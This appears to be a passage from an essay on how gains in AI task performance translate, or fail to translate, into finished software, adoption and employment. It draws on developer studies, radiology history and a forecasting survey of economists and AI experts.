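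Folding laundry, one of the early milestones, is part of a shop assistant's job in a clothing store, so machines can't do the whole job until a robot meets that milestone. The respondents expected folding after 5.5 years and the whole retail job after about 15. If no robot can yet meet the standard, folding is already about five years late. If the same difficulties with handling objects delay the rest of the job, the retail date would move from 2031 to at least 2036.

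Retail employment would be a poor test of this forecast. Self-service tills pass work from staff to customers, and online shops make many sales without a shop assistant. Both can reduce the number of sales jobs even if no machine can do what a salesperson does.

### From code to finished software

The clearest evidence so far of how gains on tasks turn into finished products comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

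| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage, from 180% more commits to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, and higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily.

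Let A be the amount of code that reaches a stage and H the human effort available there, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, which is only an illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Under this model, a forecaster could foresee enormous progress in coding and still greatly overestimate its effect on finished software.

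The effect on users was smaller still. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

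*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) partly fills that gap by following 802 developers at a private, mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The firm approached that target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. With strict controls for changes over time, AI use accounted for a rise in output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

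By April 2026, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. AI was doing much of the task that outsiders associate with programmers, but people still held the jobs, and each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests as before. He and colleagues regard the effects as an upper bound for other firms, because this firm was keen on AI and did not limit its use.

However, human review may not remain a bottleneck. Within months of the target being set, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm still had to undo changes at about the same rate. If faults really aren't increasing, AI is starting to take over one of the tasks that limited its usefulness, and an estimate based on earlier tools will understate the gains from later ones. But the faults may be taking longer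 to appear, in which case the firm will still have to fix them.

These results also go out of date quickly. A 2025 trial by METR found that experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before, but its new experiment couldn't measure the effect reliably. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

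### Reading figures on adoption and employment

AI has spread at very different speeds in different occupations. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily in 2026. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used it at all. Some employers require workers to use AI. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

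A machine can be widely used without being good at its task. In 2001 Medicare began paying for an early form of computer-aided detection in breast screening, and radiologists received $7 more per mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, the clinics that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers than before. Someone who predicted rapid adoption would have been right, even though the software did not improve diagnosis.

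Employment figures need even more care. Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But a company may prefer crediting new technology to admitting that business is poor or that it hired too many people.

If employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, AI might be doing the work that firms used to give beginners. But firms might instead have stopped hiring because borrowing had become more expensive, which would also hit the young hardest, since most new recruits are young. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs with high and low exposure to AI inside the same firm, where borrowing costs are the same. Even a fall caused by AI would show only that firms needed fewer people, not that a machine could do the whole job.

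At the firm He and colleagues studied, developers gained about equally from AI at every level of seniority, so AI did not clearly favour experienced staff. The effect on beginners is still unclear, because a firm whose junior developers produce more could hire more of them or manage with fewer.

### What economists and AI experts expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents judged how likely each scenario was to best match the world in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and manages businesses as well as highly competent chief executives, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. They gave a 47% chance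 to a moderate scenario, in which AI can do five-day coding tasks and robots can do basic housework.

Economists and AI experts barely differed about the pace of AI, giving the two scenarios combined probabilities of 61% and 62% respectively. In the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. That is only modestly above the usual forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

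Even in the rapid scenario, which comes close to HLMI, economists don't expect most people to stop working. They forecast that the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attribute about half of the fall by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They are far from certain, with an 80% range for 2050 of 45.5% to 61%.

Economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so the 3.5-point fall it would bring lowers the expected share for 2030 by only about half a point. They also point out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that firms need time to build power plants and data centres. One reader objected that the economists are treating AI as an aid to existing ways of working, whereas firms could design new factories and warehouses that don't need people.

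Respondents disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. Even a perfect record of predicting early milestones would therefore help resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement, which is about how fast AI will progress.

### Forecasts that would test the link

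If the 2016 respondents turned out to be right about nearly every milestone, that would be a good reason to believe their dates for similar tasks. It would be a weaker reason to believe their dates for occupations, because each job includes tasks missing from the list of milestones. It would be almost no reason to trust their predictions about adoption or employment, where they have no comparable record and no obvious advantage over economists.

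Progress on tasks can also lead to more or less use of AI than expected. Radiology changed less than a forecast about image reading suggested, but the people who predicted AI's 2025 benchmark scores fairly well expected the AI companies to earn only about half of the revenue they did.

The experts who predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks should also forecast the steps between that ability and changes in employment. Comparing their scores would show where their forecasts become less accurate.

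| What to forecast for a fixed date | What the outcome would help to test |
|---|---|
| The share of pull requests that firms merge without human review, and how many they later undo | Whether AI can take over the tasks that now limit software production |
| Releases per developer, and use of new apps | Whether gains on tasks reach finished products |
| The cost per mile of trucks with no driver or remote operator, on ordinary routes | Whether machines can do the whole job more cheaply |
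| The share of screening mammograms that no person reads | Whether hospitals, regulators and insurers will accept a capable machine |
| Radiologists' total hours and the number of scans | Whether extra demand makes up for saved time |
| The share of adults in the labour force in 2030 | Whether any effect on employment is large enough to show in national figures |

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts for the last row and plans to find out whether economists or AI experts were more accurate. But little change in the share by 2030 could mean either that AI progressed slowly or that highly capable AI had little effect on jobs. The forecasts for the rapid scenario would distinguish these explanations only if that scenario happened, which economists consider only 14% likely. The forecasts about trucks, software and mammograms don't depend on that scenario, so they could provide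 useful evidence sooner.
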